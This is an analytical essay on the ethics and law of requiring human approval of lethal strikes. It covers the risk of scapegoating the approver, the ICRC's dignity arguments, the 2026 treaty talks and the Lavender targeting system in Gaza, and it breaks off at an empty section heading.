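# Is mandatory human approval of lethal force worth the risk of scapegoating the approver?

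## What a human approval rule requires, and the case for and against it

A human approval rule forbids any lethal strike until a person has authorised it. That person, the approver, may be an operator at a console or a more senior commander. Many states, humanitarian organisations and ethicists support such a rule because armed forces now use software to find targets and have some weapons that can find and hit a target with nobody involved after launch. Critics reply that the approver often has little real control and ends up taking the blame for failures by the people who designed the software, gathered the intelligence or set the pace of the operation.

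In a simplified strike request, a drone films a truck parked beside a farmhouse. Software compares the footage with its training images, labels the truck a rocket launcher, gives the label a confidence score and adds the truck to a list of proposed targets. The approver's screen shows a short clip, a map position, the label and the score, perhaps with an estimate of how many people are nearby. The approver can authorise the strike, refuse it, or ask for another look if there is time. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, discusses a request that leaves only seconds to authorise. The approver cannot see how often the software has mistaken a farm vehicle for a launcher, or whether another office recorded last month that a family lives in the house.

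Software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the strike decision to people is a decision support system. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the Pentagon's, which is based on what the weapon does, regardless of how intelligent it is. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, prefer it as a starting point to a British definition that required an autonomous weapon to understand "higher level intent". No existing weapon does, so the British definition would have postponed the argument indefinitely.

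International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to spare civilians and to take precautions before they strike. An approver who lacks the time, information or authority to refuse a strike on good grounds gives only nominal approval. A rule that merely requires "approval" does not guarantee that the approver has any of these.

### Three rules that pass for one

People use the phrase "a human in the loop" for three different rules. Under approval of each strike, the weapon does not fire until a person approves. Under supervision with power to abort, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself unless the person watching stops it. Under approval at activation, a person decides to send the weapon into an area for some purpose and has no say afterwards.

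Amoroso and Tamburrini use a finer scale, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, under a supervisor who can override it and abort.
5. Software selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand, with no further human part in it.

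Levels 1 to 3 all satisfy a mandatory approval rule, and level 3 is the minimum, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's default for every weapon is level 1 or 2. They would let states agree on exceptions at level 3, for instance where planners have already chosen the target and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed, or in deserts and on the high seas, where there are no civilians. They reserve level 4 for defence against incoming objects such as shells and missiles. They reject level 5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that a person is still clearly choosing the target. The truck beside the farmhouse is a level 3 request in the kind of place where they would want more human control than level 3 provides.

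The same weapon can also operate at several levels. The Lieber Institute article *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that official American definitions are imprecise because many existing weapons meet more than one of them, depending on the operating mode. In one mode, for example, the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. That mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement during the Afghanistan campaign, so the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified to let a person pick the target by laser. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and nobody needs to intervene after activation. In that time, an enemy could move a radar next to a school. An approval rule therefore has to govern uses of a weapon, because a list of permitted models would not distinguish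 between different uses of the same model.

### The four benefits

The argument for human approval that most people think of first is that a person can catch the machine's errors. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this person the *fail-safe actor*. Their argument holds even if machines are no worse than soldiers on average, because image-recognition systems make mistakes that hardly any person would make. In adversarial tests, where researchers try to trick a system, such systems have taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon with a better overall record than human troops could therefore still cause a disaster that a human glance would have prevented, and the legal duty to take all feasible precautions seems to require that check. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued instead that machines, free of fear and anger, might follow the law better than people do, but also saw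 "daunting problems" to solve first. The fail-safe argument depends on the approver seeing the footage, which may show that a supposed launcher is a hay baler, because an approver who gets only the label has nothing to check it against.

Approval also makes the approver an *accountability attractor*, someone who must explain the decision and whom a court or commander can investigate or punish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a weapon picks its own target and kills civilians, the commander can plead that nobody could have foreseen it, while engineers, manufacturers and legal reviewers can each point to their small part or to the impossibility of testing for every battlefield. This leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly answer because the machine's behaviour was outside anyone's control. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks the worry goes away if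 commanders deploy such weapons only where they can reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a commander would then have to predict the battlefield, which is impossible when it is cluttered and changing. They borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich: a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, giving a certain order brings the outcome about and withholding it prevents the outcome. In the truck example, the approver can reliably prevent the strike by withholding approval. Giving approval reliably causes an explosion, but the strike is lawful only if the label is right.

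The third role, *moral agency enactor*, concerns respect for the people under attack, including soldiers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides whether this particular person should live or die, and that this is deeply disrespectful. Burri sees no more disrespect in such an attack than in a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the comparison reduces a decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the best-known institution on their side, wants a ban on autonomous weapons directed at people. Unlike error-catching, this benefit could remain even if approvers never stopped a mistaken strike. It is less clear that it remains when an approver clicks down a list without looking, because then too nobody has really decided whether the person on the screen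 should die.

The final argument for approval is the claim that it slows escalation. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention this in a closing remark and do not rest their case on it. If a person must approve each attack, attacks can happen only as fast as people can think and react, and two sides' weapons cannot trigger each other in a runaway exchange that starts a war nobody chose. But delay is also the rule's main military drawback. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each interception, so Amoroso and Tamburrini allow defensive exceptions. Approval from a distance also needs a working radio link, which jamming can cut. A former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks cites electronic warfare in Ukraine as a reason armed forces need weapons that can work without a link.

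### The scapegoating objection

The main objection is that the approver could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human in an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Scapegoating here means blaming someone for harm they had no real power to prevent.

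Elish's original cases came from civil technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether it had been commanded to close. Operators who trusted the panel made the accident worse. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation. All 228 people on board died. Public accounts of both accidents emphasized "human error", although engineers and managers had done much to shape what the operators and pilots could know and do.

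The approver of the truck could end up in the same position, because the software's developers are far away, the details of the system are probably secret, and the log shows one person's name and the word "approved". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, also makes the approver less likely to refuse. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the bias gets worse when a person's only job is to override decisions that a machine has already made, so supervision with power to abort may be even more likely to produce scapegoats than approval is.

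Still, applying findings about reactors and airliners to weapons requires evidence. Public investigators examine an air crash, and the manufacturer has a product to defend. The military often investigates a bad strike internally, and it may blame a junior operator or protect its own and blame nobody. Past cases can show which happens, and the friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot missile batteries in 2003 are an early test.

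The objection also resembles one of the benefits. An accountability attractor and a moral crumple zone are both people who get blamed, and they can look identical from outside, but they differ in how much control they have. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the approver to have enough control for punishment to be just. They therefore require the system to give operators information they can understand and reasons for its proposals, and training to teach operators where the system is likely to fail. Without those conditions, a rule meant to close the responsibility gap could lead to blaming approvers who had too little control to deserve it.

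### What the law and military policy now demand

No treaty in force requires a person to approve each lethal strike. Many people believe that American policy does. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) reports that defence officials have assured worried audiences at many events that there would always be a human in the loop, but that this has never been Pentagon policy.

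The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That could mean approving every strike, or it could equally mean choosing the area and launching the weapon. According to Lawfare, the directive sends certain weapons through an extra review before development but prohibits no particular type. The Department also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so with appropriate care. American policy therefore makes people answerable for using an autonomous weapon without guaranteeing them a decision on each target. The directive also exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only ranks targets for people to approve.

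The 2023 wording came under revision in 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary about the risks of haste. Gallego (2026) asked how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire, both from autonomous weapons and from the targeting recommendations of decision support systems, and requested details of any change that would reduce human judgment over force. The 90 days ended on 3 September. Congress has meanwhile tried to put some of the policy into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify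 what that judgment would involve.

International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have produced less. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In September 2026 the convention's expert group did agree on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. As Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the description covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari worries that the wording is too broad and could cover sensors that only feed a network. It may also be too narrow, because a state might take a weapon outside the description by adding an approve button, however little the person pressing it knows.

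The convention's review conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed that it should, and most participants supported work towards a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of drafting from the perspective of the treaty's supporters. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still included a plan to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three those words were gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years, to 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

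### Killing without a final human decision

While diplomats debated wording, weapons of the kind they were discussing had already killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, relays a report that around 2024 ten autonomous Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers, probably the first such deaths. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and described the method this way: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The article also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it steered itself there using a commercial Nvidia chip, with no link to the operators. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were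 sheltering.

People chose the field in one case and the petrol station in the other, so both attacks would pass a rule that requires approval only at activation. Near Bakhmut, nobody looked at each soldier before the drone struck, so nobody could have noticed that one was wounded or surrendering. Requiring approval of each strike would add that protection, and even a hurried approver might provide some of it. Zaporizhzhia is a harder case for the rule because the drone hit a building on its way to a target that people had picked. Approving the strike on the propane tanks a minute earlier would not have prevented this, though a pilot with a live video link might have steered around the building.

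Human approval should be judged against attacks like these, because armed forces can now carry them out without it. An approver who misses half the errors on a screen may still be worth having if the alternative is a drone that kills whatever it finds in a field. The case for approval is weaker where an army without the rule would have selected targets more slowly, with more people checking them, and the approver's signature makes a faster system look acceptable.

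## The Red Cross case for human decisions about killing, and the argument from dignity

The drone attack near Bakhmut is the kind of killing that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) most wants to outlaw. The ICRC is a Geneva organisation that helps people caught up in wars and promotes international humanitarian law. It has argued for years that people should make the decision to kill, so supporters of a human approval rule see it as an ally, but its proposals are narrower than such a rule in some ways and stricter in others.

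### What the ICRC asks for

In August 2017 the ICRC brought fourteen outside experts to Geneva for two days to discuss the ethics of autonomous weapons. Its 2018 report on the meeting, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, separated objections that better technology might answer, such as a weapon's failure to recognise civilians, from objections that would apply even to a perfect machine. The second group seemed more useful for policy because nobody can predict how good the technology will become. Those objections concerned agency (people would no longer make the decision to kill), moral responsibility and dignity.

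All of these come from the way an autonomous weapon works. Someone firing a remote-controlled weapon chooses to strike a specific armoured vehicle at a specific street corner at that moment. Someone activating an autonomous weapon specifies a type of vehicle, an area measured in square kilometres and a period of minutes or hours. The ICRC compared this to laying a landmine, where the soldiers who bury it know where it is but not who will step on it.

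In 2018 the ICRC wrote that ethical concerns would "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people, but it did not demand a ban and instead asked governments to decide what the limits should be. Three years later the ICRC (2021) dropped the "perhaps" and recommended new binding rules, with two bans and limits on other autonomous weapons. It has held that position since. Its fullest legal defence of the position is *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, published in October 2025 and reissued with a summary in March 2026.

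The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose workings and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, such as those with machine-learning software that can change how they behave after activation. The ICRC regards using such a weapon as little better than firing blind. The second ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. States could use other autonomous weapons, but only against certain kinds of target, within limits on time, area and scale, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

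The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes treaty language for some of this. It would prohibit any lethal autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. A second clause would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles, which stay military for as long as the weapon is active. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon, and a weapon with a stored description of the bus could not detect the change. The expert group had included this restriction in earlier drafts but later removed it.

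The first of these clauses would forbid an attack like the one near Bakhmut. It is less clear whether it would forbid the one at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because the ICRC's legal paper does not count a weapon as autonomous just because it can lock on to a target that people chose beforehand, and the drone's operators had chosen the propane tanks.

The ICRC's position does not require someone to approve each strike. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters that the organisation does not want to ban all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). Under its proposals, a ship's defensive gun could still shoot down missiles by itself while a sailor watched, ready to stop it. For the ICRC, the commander makes the main legal judgement before switching the weapon on, and must be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.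 The proposals only imply a need for approval, because if no autonomous weapon may target people, a person has to choose or confirm any human target that a weapon singles out.

The ICRC's legal paper sets no standard for how well that person must choose. It leaves out accountability, ethics and decision support systems, the last of which the ICRC addressed in a separate submission to the UN Secretary-General. The truck beside the farmhouse therefore falls outside these proposals, because software suggested the target and a person authorised the strike. If the software had suggested a man instead, one click by an approver would still take the weapon out of the proposed ban, whatever the approver knew about him.

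The organisation's public appeals are more openly moral than its legal work. Common Dreams quoted the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warning in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". In October the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) called on governments to make rules. The ICRC (2026) expressed regret that the Geneva review conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate for negotiations. On 24 November Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026). On 3 December the same blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) returned to the ban on weapons aimed at people, which the diplomats'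 text still lacks.

The ICRC has other reasons for that ban besides dignity. In its August working paper, it said it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons attacked people without a serious risk of killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also expected police forces, armed groups and criminals to get hold of such weapons. Better technology could weaken the first argument. Dignity would be a reason to want a human decision even if the machine never made a mistake, which is why it matters so much to the case for approval.

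### The argument from dignity, step by step

The best-known version comes from Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, made a related argument from the law of war. Both appear in a long article by one of their sharpest critics, the international lawyer Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. With the ICRC's contribution added, the argument runs as follows:

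1. Killing is so grave that each use of lethal force calls for a decision about whether to kill this person now. Heyns wrote that a human being "should decide afresh" every time.
2. A decision of this kind takes judgement and compassion. Whoever makes it must understand what a death is and be able to find a reason to hold fire. Asaro holds that the law of war explicitly demands both qualities from combatants.
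3. Machines have neither quality. A machine is "bloodless and without morality or mortality", in Heyns's words, however accurately it shoots.
4. When an autonomous weapon attacks someone, no human being has made such a decision about that person. The user chose only a description, an area and a period of time.
5. To kill people without such a decision is to treat them as objects. They become what Heyns called "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".
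6. Using autonomous weapons against people therefore violates their dignity, even if they are lawful targets and the weapon makes no errors.

The ICRC's argument mainly supports the move from step 4 to step 5. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier in a field, investigators can give the cause of the attack, that the soldier matched the target profile. But perhaps nobody can give a reason why it was right to kill that soldier in those circumstances, because nobody considered the question. The ICRC's report ties moral responsibility to giving reasons of this sort, and suggests that people feel justly treated partly because someone can give them. On this view, a person is fully responsible for an attack only if they intended that particular attack, and without that intention the victim is treated only as a match for the target profile. An ICRC expert made the same point more bluntly in JURIST's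 *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), describing human life reduced to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

Heller disputes step 4. He argues that an autonomous weapon decides nothing, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. On his view, whoever settled what kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack decided to kill. Even Sparrow, who thinks these weapons deeply disrespectful, has granted that one could see the robot as a tool with which an officer tries to kill someone not yet identified. The ICRC's own documents support both views. In a campaign paper, the ICRC (2026) warned of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines", but in its legal paper it insisted that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

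Heller is right that the weapon does not decide in the way a soldier does. But defenders of the argument can accept this and still say that the human decision was the wrong kind, because it was about a class of people rather than any individual in it. The disagreement then returns to step 1, and to whether the people under attack are owed a decision about them in particular.

### Cold killing

Most defenders of autonomous weapons blame atrocities on fear and anger, and point out that machines feel neither. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. During the Second Boer War the British ran their drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag". In Vietnam, American commanders wanted high body counts, and their troops came to see anyone in ordinary peasant clothes as a possible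 enemy. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, though they say that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide. They are interested in the shared methods of sorting people into fixed categories and dividing the work so that hardly anyone feels responsible.

Renic and Schwarz think such systems harm the people who run them as well as the people they target. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Orders from an authority make violence seem permissible, and they suggest that a computer's apparent neutrality can have the same effect. Routine then leaves few moments for moral questions to come up. Eventually the victims stop seeming like people. A source in American intelligence said that men on the drone programme's target lists had become "just a 'selector' to an analyst" before anyone asked whether killing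 them was legitimate.

This history makes the dignity argument more vivid and gives a practical reason to care about dignity, since armies that stop seeing people as people may also stop protecting civilians. It doesn't show that autonomous weapons dehumanise people more than other ways of fighting do, because Renic and Schwarz don't compare similar campaigns with and without them. Their examples are also a problem for the view that a human decision is enough to protect dignity, because people pulled the triggers in South Africa and Vietnam and authorised the American drone strikes. Renic and Schwarz accept that humans are poor safeguards, and expect that operators with only seconds to act will take part "without really making a decision". Their essay is therefore stronger evidence against careless approval than for approval as such.

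### Bombs and shells

Many ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered. Heller points out that the crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below. Barrage fire fills an area with shells without aiming at anyone in it. In "signature strikes", American drones attacked groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose names nobody knew. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out whatever submarine is in range. States have used such methods for decades without much ethical protest. Heller argues that if autonomous weapons are wrong for the reason given in step 4, so is most of modern warfare.

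A supporter of the dignity argument could accept that and say that modern warfare is often disrespectful. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but in its legal paper the ICRC traces that ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects. The landmine comparison therefore shows that states will give up a weapon that its victims set off, but not that they did so out of respect for enemy soldiers.

A better reply distinguishes hitting people from picking them out. A gunner aims at a position, and the shell kills whoever is there. An autonomous weapon aimed at people compares each person it detects with a profile and attacks those who match. A reason to spare someone, for example that he is crawling away with a leg wound, might come up during this comparison, and no human is involved in it. This reply deals fairly well with bombs and barrages. It works less well for signature strikes, where people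 picked out the targets but used a crude profile themselves. It hardly works for the torpedo, which picks out submarines with crews inside.

The torpedo is also a problem for the ICRC. Its proposals would still allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks and warships, so a tank crew can die without anyone having thought about them. The ICRC knew of the difficulty in 2021, when it quoted an earlier study it had written with the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, which said the ethical concerns could extend to military vehicles, aircraft and buildings with people in them. The distinction between people and tanks makes good legal sense, because a person can stop being a lawful target by surrendering, while a tank remains one. It is hard to defend on grounds of dignity, unless one thinks that people who climb into a tank have agreed to let their enemies treat them as part of it.

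### What the dead could gain

Another objection is that the person killed gains nothing from a human having made the decision. Someone under fire usually can't tell whether a human or a machine launched the missile. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen has used data from Yemen to argue that people suffer more from the threat of machines. But the data concern drones with human pilots, so Heller thinks they show at most a fear of machines in general. He adds that some people might prefer the machine. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh imagines the anguish of facing a human killer who could show pity but chooses not to. An autonomous weapon would also feel no hatred for its victim's race or religion.

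By dignity, the ICRC means that it matters how a person is killed as well as whether, including how the attackers made their decision. This argument doesn't depend on how dying feels, because people can be wronged without noticing. If a judge too lazy to read the file decides a prisoner's sentence by tossing a coin, most people would say the judge has treated the prisoner badly, even if the sentence happens to be right and the prisoner never finds out.

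A good process is much harder to defend when people die because of it. If autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think the reduction might well outweigh the lack of a proper moral decision. Sparrow agrees that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using the weapons. Amoroso, writing with other colleagues, has taken the opposite view, that no technical improvement could ever override dignity. Heller says such a position can't be rebutted, and that one can only accept or reject its premises. Few people would let 9,000 civilians die for a better decision process, so dignity is more believable as one weighty reason among several than as an absolute bar. In 2018 the ICRC answered that there was no evidence for the promised savings in civilian lives, which was a fair answer, though such evidence could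 still emerge.

An approval rule often avoids this choice, because an accurate machine can find the target and a person can still decide whether to attack it. The choice remains when jamming cuts the link to the approver, when people die because of the delay, or when approvers overrule a machine that was right.

### Whether people show mercy

Heyns thought the most offensive thing about death by machine was the loss of any hope of mercy. The ICRC similarly said in its 2021 position, which Heller quotes, that autonomous weapons remove "the possibility for restraint", because people can choose to hold fire even when the law would let them shoot.

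Heller answers that soldiers show too little mercy for this to count. The law does not require mercy, since a soldier may kill an enemy combatant at any time unless the enemy has surrendered or is out of action through capture, wounds or sickness. Heller therefore thinks Asaro was wrong to find a duty of compassion in the law. Compassion also cannot prevent mistakes. Misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq by one estimate, and 50% of those in Afghanistan by another. Many soldiers have also knowingly killed civilians. The Early Warning Project, which monitors mass killing, listed twenty places where deliberate attacks were killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. In Vietnam, about 90% of American soldiers fired at the enemy in combat.

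Mercy can also put others at risk. At Anzio in 1944, some British soldiers noticed a German soldier so absorbed in the spring weather that he had wandered into their sights. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away. Their sergeant was annoyed because the Germans would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. The philosopher Michael Walzer tells the story as an example of decency in war. Heller replies that nobody knows what the German did next, and that he may have gone on to murder prisoners.

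These points are less damaging than they look. The misidentification figures are a reason to want better checks on targets, but they are little evidence of how people act once they know whom they are looking at. The massacres happened because commanders or soldiers wanted them, and such people could also use autonomous weapons. Heller hopes that builders could install legal limits that no commander can override, but a government planning a massacre would probably control the builders too. The Vietnam figure comes from men who were in danger, whereas an approver at a console is usually safe and can more easily hold back. But distance can also dull people's feelings about killing, and Heller quotes one man who compared killing people to squashing an ant.

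The best reply to Heller is that the argument only needs mercy to be possible, not common. Renic and Schwarz admit that human beings constantly fall short of moral standards, but they object that autonomous weapons lack the capacity to meet them at all. That capacity alone may not be worth much, however. In 2016 the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher asked whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander of the aircraft might in principle relent, if in practice that will never happen. Birnbacher has a point, because the possibility of mercy matters to the people under attack only if there is a real chance that someone will show it. The soldiers at Anzio spared the German because they could see him enjoying the sunshine, whereas an approver who sees only a label and a confidence score sees nothing that could prompt mercy.

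### Is dignity too vague?

People use "dignity" to mean the worth that every human being has, the way someone behaves under pressure, or not being humiliated. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who has examined these meanings, concluded that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, and she advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Birnbacher also thinks that everything about autonomous weapons that seems contrary to dignity could be present in conventional acts of war. The argument from dignity is therefore not much help to a diplomat deciding which weapons to ban, since it applies equally to flamethrowers and drones.

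Renic and Schwarz concede that "dignity" is ambiguous, especially in war, where every weapon is made to hurt people. They reply that two weapons can do identical damage to a body and still differ morally in how the attackers chose the victim. If that is the real complaint, one can say without mentioning dignity that people whom an army singles out for killing are owed a decision by someone who can see a reason to spare them. This version is clearer, but it leaves open how much thought the decision requires, which is the hardest question for a human approval rule.

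### Does an inattentive approver count?

Suppose the software flags a man beside the farmhouse instead of a truck. The approver is tired and has a long list to get through. She sees that the entry is complete and authorises the strike without looking at the footage. A human has decided on this particular target, but has she given the man what the dignity argument says he is owed?

On one reading she has, because any human decision is enough. Killing by machine is wrong, on this reading, because no person is the author of the act, and here there is one. Some of the slogans suggest this reading. Germany told other governments in 2016 that it could not accept an autonomous system alone deciding over life and death "without any possibility for a human intervention". This standard is easy to check, since the log records who approved what.

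This argument does not show that a person must approve each strike, because the people who sent drones to the field near Bakhmut also made a human decision. If any human decision is enough, theirs was, and Heller is right that autonomous weapons are no worse for dignity than artillery. Requiring a decision about a specific target adds little if the approver doesn't look. That approver knows only slightly more about the man than a commander would have known before launching the drone, namely that something in the area matched the profile. The approver's click is recorded in a log, but it is hard to see why that should make the man's death more respectful.

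On the other reading, the approver has to pay attention to the person targeted. This fits what most supporters of the argument wrote. Heyns objected to weapons that release force without consideration of "whether there is no other way out" and without enough deliberate human choice. The ICRC warned in 2018 that relying too heavily on an algorithm's advice makes a person's decision less meaningful, even when that person formally authorises the attack. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argues that human control over attacks on people must be "meaningful". By this standard, the tired approver has failed the man on her list.

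The ICRC's distinction between a cause and a reason suggests a test of whether the approver paid enough attention to the person killed. She should be able to say why it was right to kill him at that moment, without simply repeating that the system had flagged him. To do that, she would need to see whether he was armed, wounded or trying to surrender, and who was with him. She would also need time to think and the authority to refuse. She would not need to know his life story, because hardly any killing in war would meet that standard.

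Many soldiers would fail even this test, because someone returning fire in an ambush barely thinks at all. But what people owe each other depends partly on what they are able to do, and the soldier in an ambush did not set the pace. An army that chooses to give an approver several hundred targets a day has less of an excuse.

Heller argues that people who approve strikes in real time are under much the same pressure as soldiers and rely on the same fast, error-prone intuition. The people who program and activate a weapon can take their time, so he prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people decide in advance what kinds of target are lawful and check that the weapon can attack them at least as reliably as soldiers would. This may well be the better way to reduce errors, but it can't replace attention to the person, because nobody certifying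 a weapon months in advance can know that a particular man will drop his rifle.

The second reading is more convincing, because on the first, dignity is no reason to prefer approval of each strike to approval at launch. On the second reading, an approver who does not consider the person fails to meet the requirement of dignity, and a rule requiring only a signature cannot guarantee that anyone will meet it. The rule does give someone a chance to consider the person, which a fully autonomous attack does not. The value of that chance depends on whether the approver has the time and information to use it. Israeli officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on some of the people whom a system called Lavender had marked as suspected militants, which is probably too little time to consider whether a man should die.

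## Lavender in Gaza: how many errors a brief approval can stop

Twenty seconds may be too little time to consider whether a man should die, but an approver might still notice that he is the wrong man. Catching errors is the easiest benefit of approval to quantify, and Lavender is a useful case for doing so. It is a decision support system, so the officers who used it gave the kind of approval that a mandatory rule would require. Several of them have anonymously described how they did it, but the Israeli military disputes their account.

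### What the officers said

The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham that draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said the Lavender software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The military had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched the rest of the population for people whose data looked similar.

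Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) identifies Lavender's probable method as "positive unlabeled learning". Some people in the training data are labelled "militant", everyone else is unlabelled, and the software looks for unlabelled people who resemble the labelled group. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what might raise a person's score in a system like this, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. People in a war zone change phones and addresses often for innocent reasons. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target.

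In earlier wars, the officers said, senior commanders were the only people Israel bombed in their homes. Before each attack, an officer had to collect evidence that the man was senior, find out where he lived and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of these men, and Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked most of them. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had picked and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or the reasons for a score. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people.

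A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and got through dozens a day. The only check on identity was whether the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Someone still had to consider how many civilians the strike would kill. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when the man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night.

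The people Lavender marked by mistake included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name and nickname. According to B., most of the mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or someone else. The army would then bomb that person at home with his family. Checking for a man's voice could not reveal such a mistake.

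The 10% error rate was also less stable than it sounds. Officers lowered the score needed for a strike on days when they ran short of targets, and B. said a broader definition of "Hamas operative" at times brought in civil defence workers and police. Another source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A sample taken at one threshold is poor evidence about the people a lower threshold adds, and those people are probably misidentified more often because they resemble known militants less.

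### The military's denial and later findings

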